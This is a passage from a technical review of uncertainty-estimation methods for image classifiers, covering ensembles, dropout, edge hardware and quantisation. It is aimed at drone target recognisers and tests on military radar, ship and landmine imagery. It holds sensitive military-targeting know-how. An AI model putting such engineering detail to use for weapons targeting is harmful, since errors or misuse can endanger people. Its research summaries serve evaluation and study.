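Uncertainty was a poor indicator of faulty signals. Human scorers had marked parts of the recordings as artefacts. With the second design, the single network was on average more certain about these parts than about clean signals (an AUROC of 0.44, where guessing scores 0.5), and the deep ensemble scored only 0.51. If a target recogniser behaved the same way, it could make confident identifications from a damaged or jammed sensor.

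None of the methods was consistently better than a single network at predicting where two human scorers would disagree. The scorers probably disagree where the recording is ambiguous, and averaging over more networks cannot remove that ambiguity.

Sørensen and colleagues caution that the five changed sets were fairly small and that several conditions changed at once, so the effect of each condition is unknown. They did not test dropout.

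### When the members share a mistake

Disagreement between networks can reveal a change that a single network's confidence does not. *Reliability analysis for BraTS-GoAT segmentation* (2026) tested three networks that mark tumours on brain scans, using 271 artificially damaged scans. Under the heaviest blur, disagreement rose by about 31 per cent, while a single network's confidence barely moved. Disagreement worked better as a warning about the whole image than for locating individual errors, which it did less well as the damage grew.

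This warning depends on the members disagreeing, which their shared training data can prevent. Suppose that every tank in a training set stands on grass and every truck on a road. Each network may learn to classify by the background, because this works on all the training images. When a truck drives onto grass, all five members of an ensemble may then call it a tank, even though each started training from different random weights. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026), a paper about networks that stand in for engineering simulations, points out that an ensemble never compares a new input with the training data.

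Hepburn and colleagues measure shared mistakes with "average wrong agreement", the share of pairs of networks in the ensemble that choose the same wrong class. If four of five networks classify a truck as a tank and the fifth is right, 6 of the 10 pairs share the mistake, so the value for that image is 0.6. If all five classify it as a tank, the value is 1. The calculation requires the correct label, which developers have in testing but a drone does not have in flight.

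Ensemble members can also agree for a mathematical reason, as Grefsrud, Buanes and Blaser (2025) showed with artificial data in *Calibrated and uncertain?*. They generated two-dimensional points from two overlapping classes, using formulas that gave the true probability of each class at every location. They then trained six methods on 250 to 10,000 points. Four of the methods, including an ensemble and Monte Carlo dropout, used neural networks.

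All six were fairly well calibrated where training points were plentiful. The researchers then tested them far outside that region, at about four and about thirty times the distance where the training data began to thin out. There, a good method should give each class a probability near 50 per cent, with high uncertainty. The ensemble and dropout usually gave one class almost 100 per cent, with almost no uncertainty. None of the neural-network methods showed consistently higher uncertainty where evidence was missing. A Gaussian process, a statistical model whose uncertainty normally grows with distance from the training points, met the standard on the two main datasets.

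The cause is that the gap between a ReLU network's class scores keeps growing far from the data, as Hein and colleagues described. Suppose that two ensemble members favour the same class, and that the gap equals half the distance from the data in one member and the full distance in the other. At a distance of 1, they give the class probabilities of 62 and 73 per cent, a difference of 11 percentage points. At a distance of 10, they give it 99.3 and almost 100 per cent, a difference of less than 1 point. The members therefore disagree less at the second location, even though it is much further from the data.

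Changing the network's size and training settings seldom helped. The settings that raised uncertainty far from the data mostly produced networks that performed badly on familiar points. Replacing the ReLUs with units whose output has an upper limit helped only sometimes.

Grefsrud and colleagues warn against generalising from a few simple datasets. The result may not carry over to images, because an unfamiliar vehicle need not be "far away" in this sense. Ensembles did react to unfamiliar photographs in many of the tests described above. But the experiment shows that good calibration and low disagreement can occur even when there is no evidence at all.

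The members of an ensemble can also disagree too little to prevent confident errors on a realistic task. Ovadia and colleagues trained networks to recognise 10 kinds of bacteria from their DNA, then tested them on a mixture that included 60 other kinds. The deep ensemble did best of the methods tested, but fewer than 65 per cent of the predictions it made with at least 90 per cent confidence were correct.

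### Why a threshold may stop working

Developers usually choose an abstention threshold on familiar data, for example the one that keeps errors among the accepted answers below 3 per cent. *Conformal Thinking* (2026), a study of language models, gives a formula that shows how this can fail. Let $I$ and $C$ be the numbers of incorrect and correct answers before any rejection, and let the threshold reject a share $p_i$ of the incorrect ones and $p_c$ of the correct ones. The error rate among the accepted answers is

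$$\frac{(1-p_i)\,I}{(1-p_i)\,I + (1-p_c)\,C}$$

Suppose a recogniser gets 900 of 1,000 familiar images right, and the threshold rejects 80 per cent of its errors and 10 per cent of its correct answers. That leaves 20 errors and 810 correct answers, an error rate of 2.4 per cent.

In fog, the same recogniser might get only 600 images right. Even if the threshold still rejected the same shares of errors and correct answers, the system would accept 80 errors and 540 correct answers, so 13 per cent of the accepted answers would be wrong. Those shares are likely to change too. If the threshold rejected only 40 per cent of the errors and 20 per cent of the correct answers, 33 per cent of the accepted answers would be wrong. If it rejected a larger share of correct answers than of errors, the accepted answers would be less reliable than if the system never abstained.

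*What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) found this kind of decline in practice. It compared real systems with an ideal one that rejects every wrong answer before any correct one. The gap between them widened as the shift became stronger. The tests included tissue images from a hospital system that had supplied no training data. Temperature scaling made the probabilities more accurate but did not narrow the gap on familiar data, because it barely changes which answers the system ranks as most doubtful. Deep ensembles improved this ranking.

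A statistical guarantee does not solve the problem. *SHIFT-JEV* (2026), a paper on decisions by language models, accepts a threshold only if tests on held-out data show with 90 per cent confidence that the error rate stays below a set limit. When its alarm detects a shift, it uses the stricter of two thresholds, one tested on familiar data and the other on deliberately changed data. According to the paper, no guarantee is possible for shifts the developers have not tested, and for those it reports how often the error rate exceeded the limit.

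### Reading the network's internal features

Some detectors measure how far an image's internal features lie from those of the training images, so they do not depend on disagreement between predictions. They can outperform an ensemble while running only one network. Ray (2026), in *Don't Collapse Your Features*, took features from two depths of a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 and measured their distance from the nearest class average. A very small additional network combined this distance with the prediction's entropy and its similarity to the known classes. The method's average AUROC on three kinds of unfamiliar image was 0.948, compared with 0.883 for a five-network deep ensemble.

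The additional network had trained on noise and on 5,000 photographs of house numbers, and the tests included both types of image. The lead was smaller on photographs of other objects, which were not in its training data (0.908 against 0.878). A version trained without the house numbers still averaged 0.938. A plain distance measure scored only 0.679, though its less accurate network may explain part of the difference.

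The choice of features determines which changes such a detector can find. *Tippett-minimum Fusion of Representation-space Diffusion Models for Multi-Encoder Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) examined a pretrained network whose features hardly change when an image is damaged, which helps with recognition but leaves a distance measure with almost nothing to separate damaged images from clean ones. The features of a ResNet-50 had the opposite weakness, with an AUROC of 0.936 on damaged photographs but only 0.775 on photographs of unfamiliar objects from CIFAR-100.

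## What have measurements on small computers shown?

Researchers usually compare uncertainty methods on desktop graphics cards, but some have measured the methods' time, energy and memory use on boards small enough for a drone. The networks they tested recognised movements and spoken words, classified small photographs or estimated distances. The results are therefore better evidence of the computing resources each method needs than of how well a target recogniser would identify a vehicle as unknown.

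### Repeated passes on older Jetsons

Qendro and colleagues ran their 2021 tests on two Jetson modules older than the Orin family, the TX2 with 8 GB of memory and the less powerful Nano with 4 GB. Besides the network that sorts motion-sensor readings into six activities, they trained the same five-layer design to distinguish standing, walking, sitting and lying, and to recognise ten spoken words. They added realistic disturbances to the recordings, such as a rotated sensor or background noise.

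One study compared 3 to 30 dropout passes, ensembles of 3, 5 and 10 networks, and a new method that needs only one pass. The new method took 9 to 19 milliseconds per input, at most 20 per cent longer than the plain network. Dropout took up to 28 times as long as the new method, and ensembles took 2 to 8 times as long. The highest ratios are close to what would be expected from running 30 passes or 10 networks one after another, so the software probably gained little from batching. Energy use followed the same pattern.

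On the Nano, an ensemble of five made heavy use of swap memory, the slower storage that the operating system uses when main memory is full. The cause was probably TensorFlow, the general-purpose software that ran the networks, because it needs a lot of working memory and five-layer networks are small. The earlier estimate of about 38 MB for five small classifiers was for compiled networks, not networks run in TensorFlow. The published times don't include loading networks into memory, so an ensemble that has to load its members from storage would take longer.

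### Calculating dropout's spread in one pass

Qendro and colleagues propose replacing dropout's random samples with a calculation. Each layer passes on a mean and a variance for each unit, instead of the usual single number. These describe how the unit's output would vary over many dropout passes.

Suppose each input $i$ to a layer has mean $\mu_i$ and variance $\sigma_i^2$, and stays on with probability $c$. For an output with weights $w_i$ and a constant term $b$, the rules are

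$$\mu_{\text{out}} = \sum_i c\,\mu_i w_i + b, \qquad \sigma_{\text{out}}^2 = \sum_i \big(c(\mu_i^2+\sigma_i^2) - c^2\mu_i^2\big)\,w_i^2$$

If a single input always equals 2 and has a weight of 3 and a 50 per cent chance of staying on, the output is 6 in half of the passes and 0 in the other half. The formulas correctly give a mean of 3 and a variance of $(0.5 \times 4 - 0.25 \times 4) \times 9 = 9$, and so a standard deviation of 3.

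The next layer treats this output as a bell curve with that mean and variance. Rectified linear units replace the negative part of the curve with zero, and an exact formula gives the mean and variance of the result. At the end of the network, the software draws many sets of class scores from the final bell curves, applies softmax to each set and averages the results. This takes very little computation because the network runs only once. The method works on any network of this type that was trained with dropout.

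The calculation is approximate because it treats the units in a layer as independent. If dropout removes a unit that raises the scores for both "tank" and "truck", both scores fall and the gap between them barely changes. The method treats these changes as independent, so it overstates the uncertainty about which class is right. It understates that uncertainty when the unit raises one score and lowers the other.

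The method identified the six activities correctly 94.8 per cent of the time, compared with 91.5 per cent for the plain network, 92.6 for thirty dropout passes and 92.8 for ten separate networks. The method approximates dropout, so its higher accuracy is surprising. One difference is that Qendro and colleagues also gave its first layer, but not the dropout networks, the standard deviation of the training data, as if every sensor reading were uncertain by that amount.

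The paper's likelihood figures are harder to accept. The negative log-likelihood for activity recognition ranges from 2.6 for the new method to 42 for the plain network. A classifier that gave each of the six activities the same probability would score about 1.8 on the usual measure, so these figures must measure something else. The paper's formula is the one for predicting numbers with a bell curve. The paper's evidence on time and energy is stronger than its evidence on the quality of the uncertainty estimates, and it did not test any of the methods on activities or words missing from the training data. A method that reproduces dropout's spread would also reproduce its weaknesses, including that the spread need not shrink as data accumulate.

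### Running one member per frame

A camera on a moving vehicle photographs the same scene many times, so software can run a different member of the ensemble on each frame, in rotation. Each frame then needs only one forward pass, and at 30 frames a second a five-member ensemble completes a rotation in a sixth of a second. The computer still has to keep every member in memory, whereas dropout needs only one network and a new random mask for each frame.

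The software must also work out which parts of successive frames show the same thing. Sudhakar, Karaman and Sze (2026), in *UfM*, describe a method from 2018 that did this for dropout by tracking pixels from frame to frame, which required a second network. Their own method, UfM\*, uses the camera's position instead. It applies to networks that estimate the distance to every point in a picture from a single camera. The estimates often flicker as the camera moves, and they cannot all be right if the scene is still. UfM\* therefore treats the flicker as a sign of uncertainty. It has five steps:

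1. One network estimates the distance of every pixel in the new frame.
2. The software groups neighbouring pixels into regions and describes each region as a three-dimensional bell curve, with a centre and a spread.
3. It uses the camera's movement to work out where the regions from earlier frames should appear in the new picture, and matches the ones that overlap.
4. It measures how far apart the matched regions are in space and updates a running average of this disagreement.
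5. It gives each pixel the disagreement of the regions around it.

If one frame puts a wall 4 metres away and the next puts it 5 metres away, the squared distance is 1 square metre, plus a term for any change in the region's shape. The average weights each new measurement according to how many pixels support it. A room needs only a few hundred regions, which take up tens of kilobytes. An earlier version stored every point separately and needed about 75 MB.

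### What the video method saved

Sudhakar and colleagues measured energy and time on a Jetson AGX Orin set to 30 watts, with images of 224 by 224 pixels. Their main depth network, which uses a ResNet-50, was trained on one collection of indoor scenes and tested on 100 video sequences from another. An additional output estimated the noise in each prediction, a measure of aleatoric uncertainty.

The table shows the extra computing resources each method needs when added to the depth network. Calibration error here measures the gap between the network's confidence that the true distance is within 25 per cent of its estimate and how often it actually was. Lower values are better in every column.

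| Method | Added energy per image (millijoules) | Added memory (MB) | Negative log-likelihood | Calibration error (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise estimate only | 10 | 0.01 | 4.10 | 24 |
| Dropout, ten passes | 1,854 | 0.01 | 3.87 | 24 |
| BatchEnsemble, ten members | 1,580 | 2 | 2.15 | 22 |
| Deep ensemble of ten | 1,857 | 1,245 | 1.33 | 17 |
| UfM\* with noise estimate | 61 | 0.04 | 1.11 | 13 |
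| UfM\* with BatchEnsemble | 123 | 2 | 1.01 | 11 |
| UfM\* with deep ensemble | 66 | 1,245 | 0.96 | 12 |

With a single network and its noise estimate, UfM\* had a lower calibration error than the deep ensemble, and its added energy use was 3 per cent of the ensemble's. The calibration errors have margins of 2 points for UfM\* and 3 points for the ensemble, and the resulting ranges overlap slightly. UfM\* also did 28 per cent better on a second measure of calibration.

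The 3 per cent figure excludes the energy used by the depth network, which both systems have to run. The published shares suggest that the complete system used about 0.2 joules per image with UfM\* and 2.1 with the ensemble, so the saving is closer to tenfold than thirtyfold. Total memory also fell about tenfold, from 1,383 to 139 MB.

The depth network took 27 ms per image. The ensemble took 279 ms, so it could process fewer than four images a second. UfM\* added about 2 ms on the GPU and 23 ms on the CPU, and the two processors can work on different images at the same time.

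In this test, ten dropout passes used as much energy as ten separate networks and were hardly better calibrated than the noise estimate alone. Sudhakar and colleagues had applied dropout only in the second half of the network, but each pass seems to have repeated the first half as well, given how much energy the passes used. BatchEnsemble needed almost no extra memory but used only 15 per cent less energy than the deep ensemble, as expected from a method that does nearly the same arithmetic.

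The saving is smaller for small networks, because the work in UfM\* depends on the number of pixels, not the size of the network. FastDepth, a compact depth network, needs 12 ms and 16 MB. UfM\* added 55 millijoules per image, which was 9 per cent of what an ensemble added but more than half of the system's total energy use.

Sudhakar and colleagues also ran FastDepth on a miniature car with a Raspberry Pi 5, a cheap single-board computer. The network ran on the camera's built-in neural-network chip, and UfM\* ran on two processor cores at 30 frames a second. UfM\* used 63 millijoules per image, or about 1.9 watts, roughly as much as the camera and the depth network used together.

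### Where the video method fails

UfM\* assumes that nothing in the scene moves. A truck travelling at 10 metres a second covers a third of a metre between frames at 30 frames a second, so its position would appear inconsistent even if the network estimated every distance perfectly. The method also needs the camera's position and direction for each frame. Its results got worse as the researchers added errors to these, although small errors did little harm. When they skipped frames, successive views overlapped less and the benefit shrank.

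Disagreement between frames measures how steady the estimates are, so it doesn't reveal a mistake that the network repeats in every frame. In outdoor tests in forests, in cities and on roads, the indoor networks' accuracy was close to zero, yet both the ensemble and UfM\* reported fairly low uncertainty. The distance estimates may have varied by only a metre or so while all of them were wrong by tens or hundreds of metres.

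A target recogniser produces class probabilities, not distances, so neither the calibration result nor the 3 per cent figure applies to it. Running one member per frame could still save most of an ensemble's computation, because that saving does not depend on the task. Disagreement between members would have similar weaknesses as a sign of error. Members may disagree when a vehicle turns or passes behind a tree, even if the recogniser has made no error, and they may all agree on an unlisted vehicle that looks like a tank in every frame.

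### Microcontrollers

A microcontroller is a complete computer on one chip, with far less memory than a Jetson. In *TCUQ*, Lamaakal, Yahyati and colleagues (2025) tested uncertainty methods on two microcontrollers. The smaller one, an STM32L432KC, has 64 kilobytes (KB) of working memory and 256 KB of permanent storage. An 8 GB Jetson module has about 31,000 times as much memory as this chip has storage. The compiled MobileNetV2 classifier, at 7.5 MB, would need about 30 times the chip's storage.

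Their method, TCUQ, runs one network once per input and keeps a short record of the last 16 to 20 results. It combines four signs of trouble into one score:

- The class probabilities differ from those one, two and four inputs earlier.
- The internal features have changed.
- The chosen class has changed.
- The top probability is low, or close to the second.

The developers fit the weight of each sign beforehand, using labelled examples that include damaged and unfamiliar inputs. In use, the system abstains when an input's score is among the highest of recent scores, up to a set share of inputs. The threshold for abstaining therefore adapts to new conditions without labels. But if fog made nearly every answer unreliable, the threshold would rise with the scores and the system would still accept most answers.

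On the smaller chip, the program for classifying CIFAR-10 photographs took up 188 KB with a plain network and 201 KB with TCUQ. A deep ensemble did not fit, and neither did an early-exit ensemble, which attaches extra classifiers to the middle layers of one network and averages their answers. Both ensembles fit when built from a smaller network that recognises spoken words. Lamaakal and colleagues did not run dropout on the chips.

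The reported timings are unreliable. One table gives 58.3 ms for the plain CIFAR-10 network on the larger chip, and another gives 8.3 ms. In one comparison, TCUQ is faster than the plain network and uses less energy, even though it runs that network and then does further calculations. The deep ensemble took only 1.5 to 1.9 times as long as one network, even though it normally had five members. The finding that the ensembles did not fit is easier to believe, because so little storage was left.

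TCUQ distinguished CIFAR-10 photographs from house numbers with an AUROC of 0.93, compared with 0.92 for the deep ensemble and 0.88 for the plain network. The ensemble had the better negative log-likelihood on familiar photographs, 0.365 against 0.427 for TCUQ. TCUQ had the advantage of weights fitted on some changed data. CIFAR-10 is a poor test of a method that looks for consistency over time, because it consists of separate photographs, not frames of one scene.

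### Dropout on reconfigurable chips

Field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs) can make dropout faster because engineers can design the circuits for it. For each unit, a dropout circuit needs only a random number, a comparison and a switch that passes on either the unit's output or zero.

Fan, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *When Monte-Carlo Dropout Meets Multi-Exit*, save time in three ways. They put dropout only near the outputs, so only the last layers need repeating. They add early exits, so each pass gives several predictions. They also build several copies of the dropout circuits, which process different samples at the same time.

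Suppose a network has three exits that together need 5 per cent as much arithmetic as its main body. The chip gets 30 predictions by running the main body once and each exit ten times, which takes $1 + 10 \times 0.05 = 1.5$ times the arithmetic of the main body. Thirty complete passes would take $30 \times 1.05 = 31.5$ times the arithmetic of the main body, or 21 times as much as the first method.

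As the number of samples grew, the delay barely changed with parallel circuits but rose with one shared circuit. The parallel version uses more of the chip, so designers with a small FPGA may have to process some samples in turn. Fan and colleagues report that their design is more energy-efficient than ordinary processors, graphics processors and earlier FPGA designs.

These delays are estimates from the design software for a Xilinx Kintex chip, not timings of a running board. The test networks were also small: LeNet-5 for handwritten digits, ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10 and VGG-11 for house numbers. A detector with an input of 640 by 640 pixels processes 400 times as many pixels as a CIFAR-10 network, so it would leave much less room on the chip for parallel copies.

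In the 2021 FPGA test, extra passes with dropout in the last layer took almost no time but hardly improved calibration. The early exits may give more useful samples, since each one uses features from a different depth of the network.

### Storing numbers with fewer bits

Quantisation makes a network smaller by replacing its 32-bit numbers with short integers. The usual rule is

$$f = S\,(q - Z)$$

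where $f$ is the original number, $q$ the integer that replaces it, $S$ the size of one step and $Z$ the integer that stands for zero. With 8 bits there are 256 possible integers, so outputs between 0 and 6 are rounded to steps of about 0.02. With 3 bits there are eight, and the steps are about 0.86.

In *On the Effects of Quantisation on Model Uncertainty in Bayesian Neural Networks*, Ferianc, Maji and colleagues (2021) tested how this rounding affects dropout and two other approximate Bayesian methods. They used LeNet-5 on handwritten digits and ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with 20 samples per prediction. After normal training, they trained each network for another ten epochs with simulated rounding so that its weights could adjust.

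Networks with 8-bit weights and 7-bit outputs between layers showed no significant loss of accuracy or of quality in the uncertainty. At lower precision, dropout failed on handwritten digits when the outputs between layers had 3 bits, while the other methods still worked. On CIFAR-10, every method, including the ordinary network, failed at 4 bits or fewer.

Dropout is more sensitive because it enlarges the surviving outputs to make up for the missing ones. At a dropout rate of 50 per cent it doubles them, so a range of 0 to 6 becomes 0 to 12. The same eight integers then cover twice the range, so each step is twice as large.

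The collapsed dropout network gave very high uncertainty for everything, both the familiar digits and the pictures of clothing that served as unfamiliar inputs. It therefore scored excellently on the paper's main measure, the average entropy on unfamiliar images, even though it had stopped working. Ferianc and colleagues conclude that quantisation leaves the quality of the uncertainty unchanged or improves it, but a rise in average entropy does not show that a network can still separate familiar images from unfamiliar ones.

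They expected 8-bit networks to need a quarter of the memory and to run two to four times as fast, but they did not measure speed. The speedup depends on the hardware and software. On the Jetson Orin Nano, the fruit detector ran no faster with 8-bit numbers than with 16-bit ones.

### When the 8-bit network gives a different answer

Losses at 8 bits were larger in a more recent test. Kotla and Gomez (2026), in *Detecting Unreliable Classifications from Quantized Models*, trained four kinds of network to classify growths in breast X-rays as malignant or benign, then converted each network to 8 bits without further training. They tested the networks on an Apple M4 Pro computer, so the results concern accuracy and not speed on a small board.

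The F1 score in the table, where higher is better, combines the share of malignant growths that a network detected with the share of its "malignant" predictions that were correct.

| Network | Accuracy, 32-bit (%) | Accuracy, 8-bit (%) | F1, 32-bit (%) | F1, 8-bit (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 73.0 | 66.5 | 66.9 | 63.0 |
| VGG-16 | 72.4 | 70.3 | 65.7 | 62.2 |
| Wide ResNet-50 | 69.5 | 68.5 | 65.1 | 51.5 |
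| ViT-B/16 | 71.7 | 65.3 | 61.3 | 23.7 |

The wide ResNet lost only 1 point of accuracy, but its F1 score fell by almost 14 points, so measuring accuracy alone would have missed some of the damage. The losses were larger than those Ferianc and colleagues found, perhaps because the networks were not retrained, though the images and most of the networks were also different.

Kotla and Gomez also compared the probabilities that the 32-bit and 8-bit versions gave for each image. The two versions of ResNet-50 differed strongly on 11 per cent of the predictions. The 8-bit version was right on 30 per cent of these and on 71 per cent of the rest. The two versions of the other networks differed strongly on 5 to 18 per cent of predictions, and the 8-bit versions were right on 26 to 45 per cent of these.

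This result follows partly from having only two classes. When two versions of a network differ strongly, they usually give opposite answers, so one of them must be right. The 32-bit ResNet-50 was right on about 70 per cent of the disputed images, and the 8-bit version was right on the other 30 per cent or so. The comparison therefore finds images on which rounding changed the answer, but not mistakes that both versions share.

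The check needs no correct labels, so developers can run it on pictures from a new region before anyone has identified the objects in them. It is less suitable in flight, because the computer would also have to store and run the 32-bit network, which quantisation is meant to avoid.

The two versions of each network that Kotla and Gomez tested came from the same training run, and rounding alone made them disagree. They did not test ensembles, but disagreement among the 8-bit members of an ensemble could likewise come partly from rounding, and a system might treat it as a sign that an image is unfamiliar. With an abstention threshold or temperature fitted on the 32-bit networks, the system may then reject the wrong images. Developers need to refit these settings on the compressed network that will run on the board, and test that same network on both familiar and unfamiliar images.

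## What do tests on military imagery show?

Researchers have also tested uncertainty methods on the kinds of image that armed forces use: radar images of vehicles and ships, hyperspectral images (which record hundreds of wavelengths for each pixel), and camera images of drones and munitions. Real military data are expensive to collect and often secret, so many tests use simulated images, and some tests are very small.

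### Unknown vehicles in radar images

Flynn, Ebersole and Zelnio (2025), in *The Comparability of Model Fusion to Measured Data in Confuser Rejection*, came closest to testing a deep ensemble on a type of vehicle it had not been trained to recognise. Two of the three work at the US Air Force Research Laboratory. They trained ResNet-18 networks to recognise ten types of target and reject three others. Most of the training images came from a simulator that calculates how radar waves bounce off a three-dimensional model of a vehicle. They added up to 250 measured images, then tested the networks on other measured images, including some of types missing from the training set.

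Their score does not use disagreement. Each network turns an image into 128 features, $\phi_m(x)$, and the ensemble averages the lengths of these lists of numbers:

$$F(x) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\lVert \phi_m(x)\rVert$$

Training rewards large features for the ten targets and features near zero for the three other types, so a small $F$ suggests that the vehicle is not a target. The AUROC in the table measures how well $F$ separates targets from other vehicles. In the last column, an answer is right if the system names a target correctly or rejects a vehicle that is not a target.

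| Training images | Networks | AUROC | Targets named correctly (%) | Accuracy with rejection (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated only | 1 | 0.823 | 43.2 | 41.2 |
| Simulated only | 25 | 0.797 | 35.2 | 31.6 |
| Simulated and 250 measured | 1 | 0.912 | 86.2 | 71.0 |
| Simulated and 250 measured | 25 | 0.952 | 92.2 | 74.0 |

The ensemble did better on all three metrics with 250 measured images but worse with none, probably because training on simulated images led all the networks to make similar mistakes. Flynn and colleagues say that averaging only reinforced the poor performance of the individual networks. The measured images helped more than the extra networks. They raised a single network's AUROC by 0.089, and going from 1 to 25 networks then added 0.040.

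Each single-network row describes one trained network, so chance may explain some of the differences. The test set also seems to have included the three vehicle types the networks had learned to reject, which would make the AUROC higher than for entirely new vehicles. Even the best ensemble lost 18 points of accuracy when it had to reject other vehicles as well as name the ten targets, largely because it mistook many of those vehicles for two of the targets.

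A 2021 University of Pretoria dissertation, *Improved explainability through uncertainty estimation in automatic target recognition of SAR images*, compared a Bayesian neural network with an ordinary one. The Bayesian network was less accurate on radar targets (93.1 per cent against 96.8) but less overconfident on unfamiliar data. In large radar scenes, its uncertainty was highest near shadows and groups of trees. Retraining it on mistakes it had been uncertain about lowered its uncertainty but also made it worse at detecting targets.

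### Ships from two satellites

*Cross-Dataset Transfer and Unknown-Class Detection in Imbalanced SAR Ship Classification* tested a naturally occurring change in image data. Its two sets of radar images come from different satellites, with resolutions of about 1.5 metres and about 20 metres. The researchers froze the weights of six pretrained networks and trained a small classifier on top of each to distinguish cargo ships, tankers and fishing vessels.

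The classifiers did badly when the satellite changed. One trained on the coarser images labelled almost every ship in the finer images as cargo. Its accuracy was still 64 per cent, because that share of the ships were cargo ships.

To test for unknown objects, the researchers left out one type of ship at a time and checked whether an uncertainty score could detect it. The table shows the range over the six combinations of satellite and missing type. For each combination, the researchers reported only the best of the six networks, so the figures somewhat overstate how well a typical network did.

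| Score | Lowest AUROC | Highest AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Variance over ten dropout passes | 0.49 | 0.52 |
| Softmax confidence | 0.42 | 0.75 |
| Distance to the nearest class average | 0.48 | 0.88 |

Dropout was no better than guessing, and it was also close to guessing at flagging errors on known ships. The researchers attribute this to using dropout only in the small classifier, which fits earlier evidence that dropout in the last layers misses many changes in the input.

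However, the dropout result is suspiciously poor. Class probabilities usually vary most between passes when two classes are nearly tied, and softmax confidence is low in the same cases, so the two scores should tend to agree. Yet for one missing type, softmax confidence reached 0.75, while dropout variance reached at most 0.52 with the same network. The set-up may have been faulty, and the test provides little evidence about dropout applied throughout a network.

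Distance worked best overall but failed for tankers in the coarser images. Its performance at flagging errors on known ships was also often close to chance, so it could not replace a score designed for that task.

### Simulated ship wakes

In *Uncertainty Quantification in Data Fusion Classifier for Ship-Wake Detection*, Costa, Sobien and colleagues (2024) trained small networks to tell whether a simulated radar image shows a ship's wake. They had only 224 images, 192 with a visible wake and 32 without. They rotated the training images by multiples of 45 degrees and tested the networks on images rotated by 30, 60 and 105 degrees, each 15 degrees from the nearest training angle. Each dropout prediction used 100 passes through the network.

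The table shows the Matthews correlation coefficient at the unfamiliar angles. The coefficient is 1 when every answer is right and about 0 for guessing. C, S and X are radar wavelength bands.

| Radar band | Ordinary network | Average of dropout passes | Test on all dropout passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | 0.575 | 0.575 | 0.878 |
| S | 0.548 | 0.469 | 0.351 |
| X | 0.523 | 0.448 | 0.637 |
| All three combined | 0.356 | 0.476 | 0.838 |

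Averaging the passes gave little or no benefit in most cases. The last column uses the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. The gap ranges from 0, when the distributions are identical, to 1, when they do not overlap. The software compares an image's 100 predictions first with those for familiar images that show a wake, then with those for familiar images that don't. For one wake image, the gap was 0.47 at a familiar angle and 1.0 after a 30-degree turn.

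If both gaps exceed 0.9, the software labels the image as a wake at an unfamiliar angle. This rule relies on the researchers knowing in advance that turning a picture of open sea hardly changes it, so an image that matches neither group must contain a wake. Costa and colleagues acknowledge that other changes, such as added noise, could break the rule. A target recogniser could treat an image that matches no group as unfamiliar, but it couldn't identify the vehicle.

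The ordinary network may not have needed dropout. Its average precision, a measure that doesn't depend on one threshold, was at least 0.998 for every band. The network therefore gave nearly all the wake images a higher probability than the images without wakes, and most of its errors came from a threshold set on familiar angles. This evidence is weaker than the number of tests suggests, because only about six of the 45 test images had no wake and the researchers reused the same images at every angle.

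### Deliberately manipulated images

An adversary can alter an image so that a recogniser misclassifies it. Ye and colleagues tested whether epistemic uncertainty can be used to detect such images, using the MSTAR radar images of ten types of army vehicle. Three ordinary networks correctly classified 97 to 98 per cent of the unaltered images, but only 8 to 48 per cent of the altered ones. The researchers then trained Bayesian versions of the networks with variational inference, sampled several sets of weights for each image, and used the mutual information as the measure of epistemic uncertainty to flag altered images.

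The Bayesian networks flagged 66 to 86 per cent of the manipulated images when the threshold allowed false alarms on 10 per cent of untouched ones, and 81 to 92 per cent when it allowed false alarms on 20 per cent.

Those rates would produce mostly false alarms if manipulation were rare. Suppose 10 of 1,000 images are manipulated, and the system flags 90 per cent of them and 20 per cent of the rest. It raises 9 correct alarms and 198 false ones, so about 4 per cent of its alarms are correct. The method for choosing the threshold also requires a set of images, half of them manipulated. An adversary who used a different manipulation might get past that threshold. The published curves compare the alarm with guessing, not with a deep ensemble or dropout.

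In *Uncertainty Quantification in Surface Landmines and UXO Classification Using MC Dropout*, Lekhak, Ientilucci and colleagues (2025) tested dropout on images of landmines and unexploded ordnance (UXO) lying on the ground. They trained a ResNet-50 on simulated images of grenades, landmines, projectiles and rockets, and ran 100 passes with dropout before the last layer.

Lekhak and colleagues report individual examples rather than detection rates. The network's uncertainty was 0.22 on one untouched picture. It misclassified five manipulated versions of that picture, with higher uncertainties of 0.28, 0.43, 0.56, 2.45 and 5.61. But it correctly classified an ordinary noisy picture from its training set with an uncertainty of 0.84, so a threshold that caught all five manipulated versions would also reject that correct answer. The researchers describe the work as a proof of concept and call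 for tests on real data.

### Painted discs in a simulated suburb

Sandia National Laboratories, a US Department of Energy laboratory, has compared several methods on one simulated hyperspectral scene. The scene imitates part of Rochester, New York, with 211 wavelengths for each square-metre pixel. The researchers added 125 discs painted green as targets, with radii from 0.1 to 4 metres, some partly hidden by leaves. The networks classified each pixel by whether it contained any of the green paint.

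*Target Detection on Hyperspectral Images*, by Ries, Adams and Zollweg (2022), compared two ways to train the same Bayesian network. Variational inference represents each weight with its own bell curve. Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) samples settings of the weights in proportion to their posterior probability, so with enough time it approaches the exact Bayesian answer. MCMC was practical here because the network had only about 500 weights.

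The researchers trained on half of one scene and tested on the other half under nine combinations of atmosphere and time of day. They separately analysed "high-confidence" pixels, for which the network assigned at least an 80 per cent probability that the chance of paint was either below 20 or above 80 per cent. Among high-confidence pixels that were one-fifth paint, the MCMC network found 95 per cent of the targets at a false alarm rate of 5 per cent, while the variational network found 25 per cent. On pixels with more than 40 per cent paint, the two performed about equally.

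Training took 21 minutes with MCMC and 4 seconds with variational inference, although the variational version needed much more expert tuning. Readers can therefore infer little about the quality of a network's uncertainty from the word "Bayesian" unless they also know the training method. The radar networks of Ye and colleagues used variational inference, the weaker method in this comparison, but they were convolutional networks far larger than Sandia's.

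In *Hyperspectral Image Target Detection Using Deep Ensembles for Robust Uncertainty Quantification*, Sahay, Ries and colleagues compared the MCMC network with two ensembles of ten networks each, again training on one scene and testing on all nine. One ensemble used dense networks, which connect every unit in one layer to every unit in the next. The other used convolutional networks, which here compared neighbouring values in a compressed version of the spectrum. The table shows the share of high-confidence pixels at noon.

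| Atmosphere | MCMC network (%) | Dense ensemble (%) | Convolutional ensemble (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-latitude summer, as in training | 81 | 99 | 91 |
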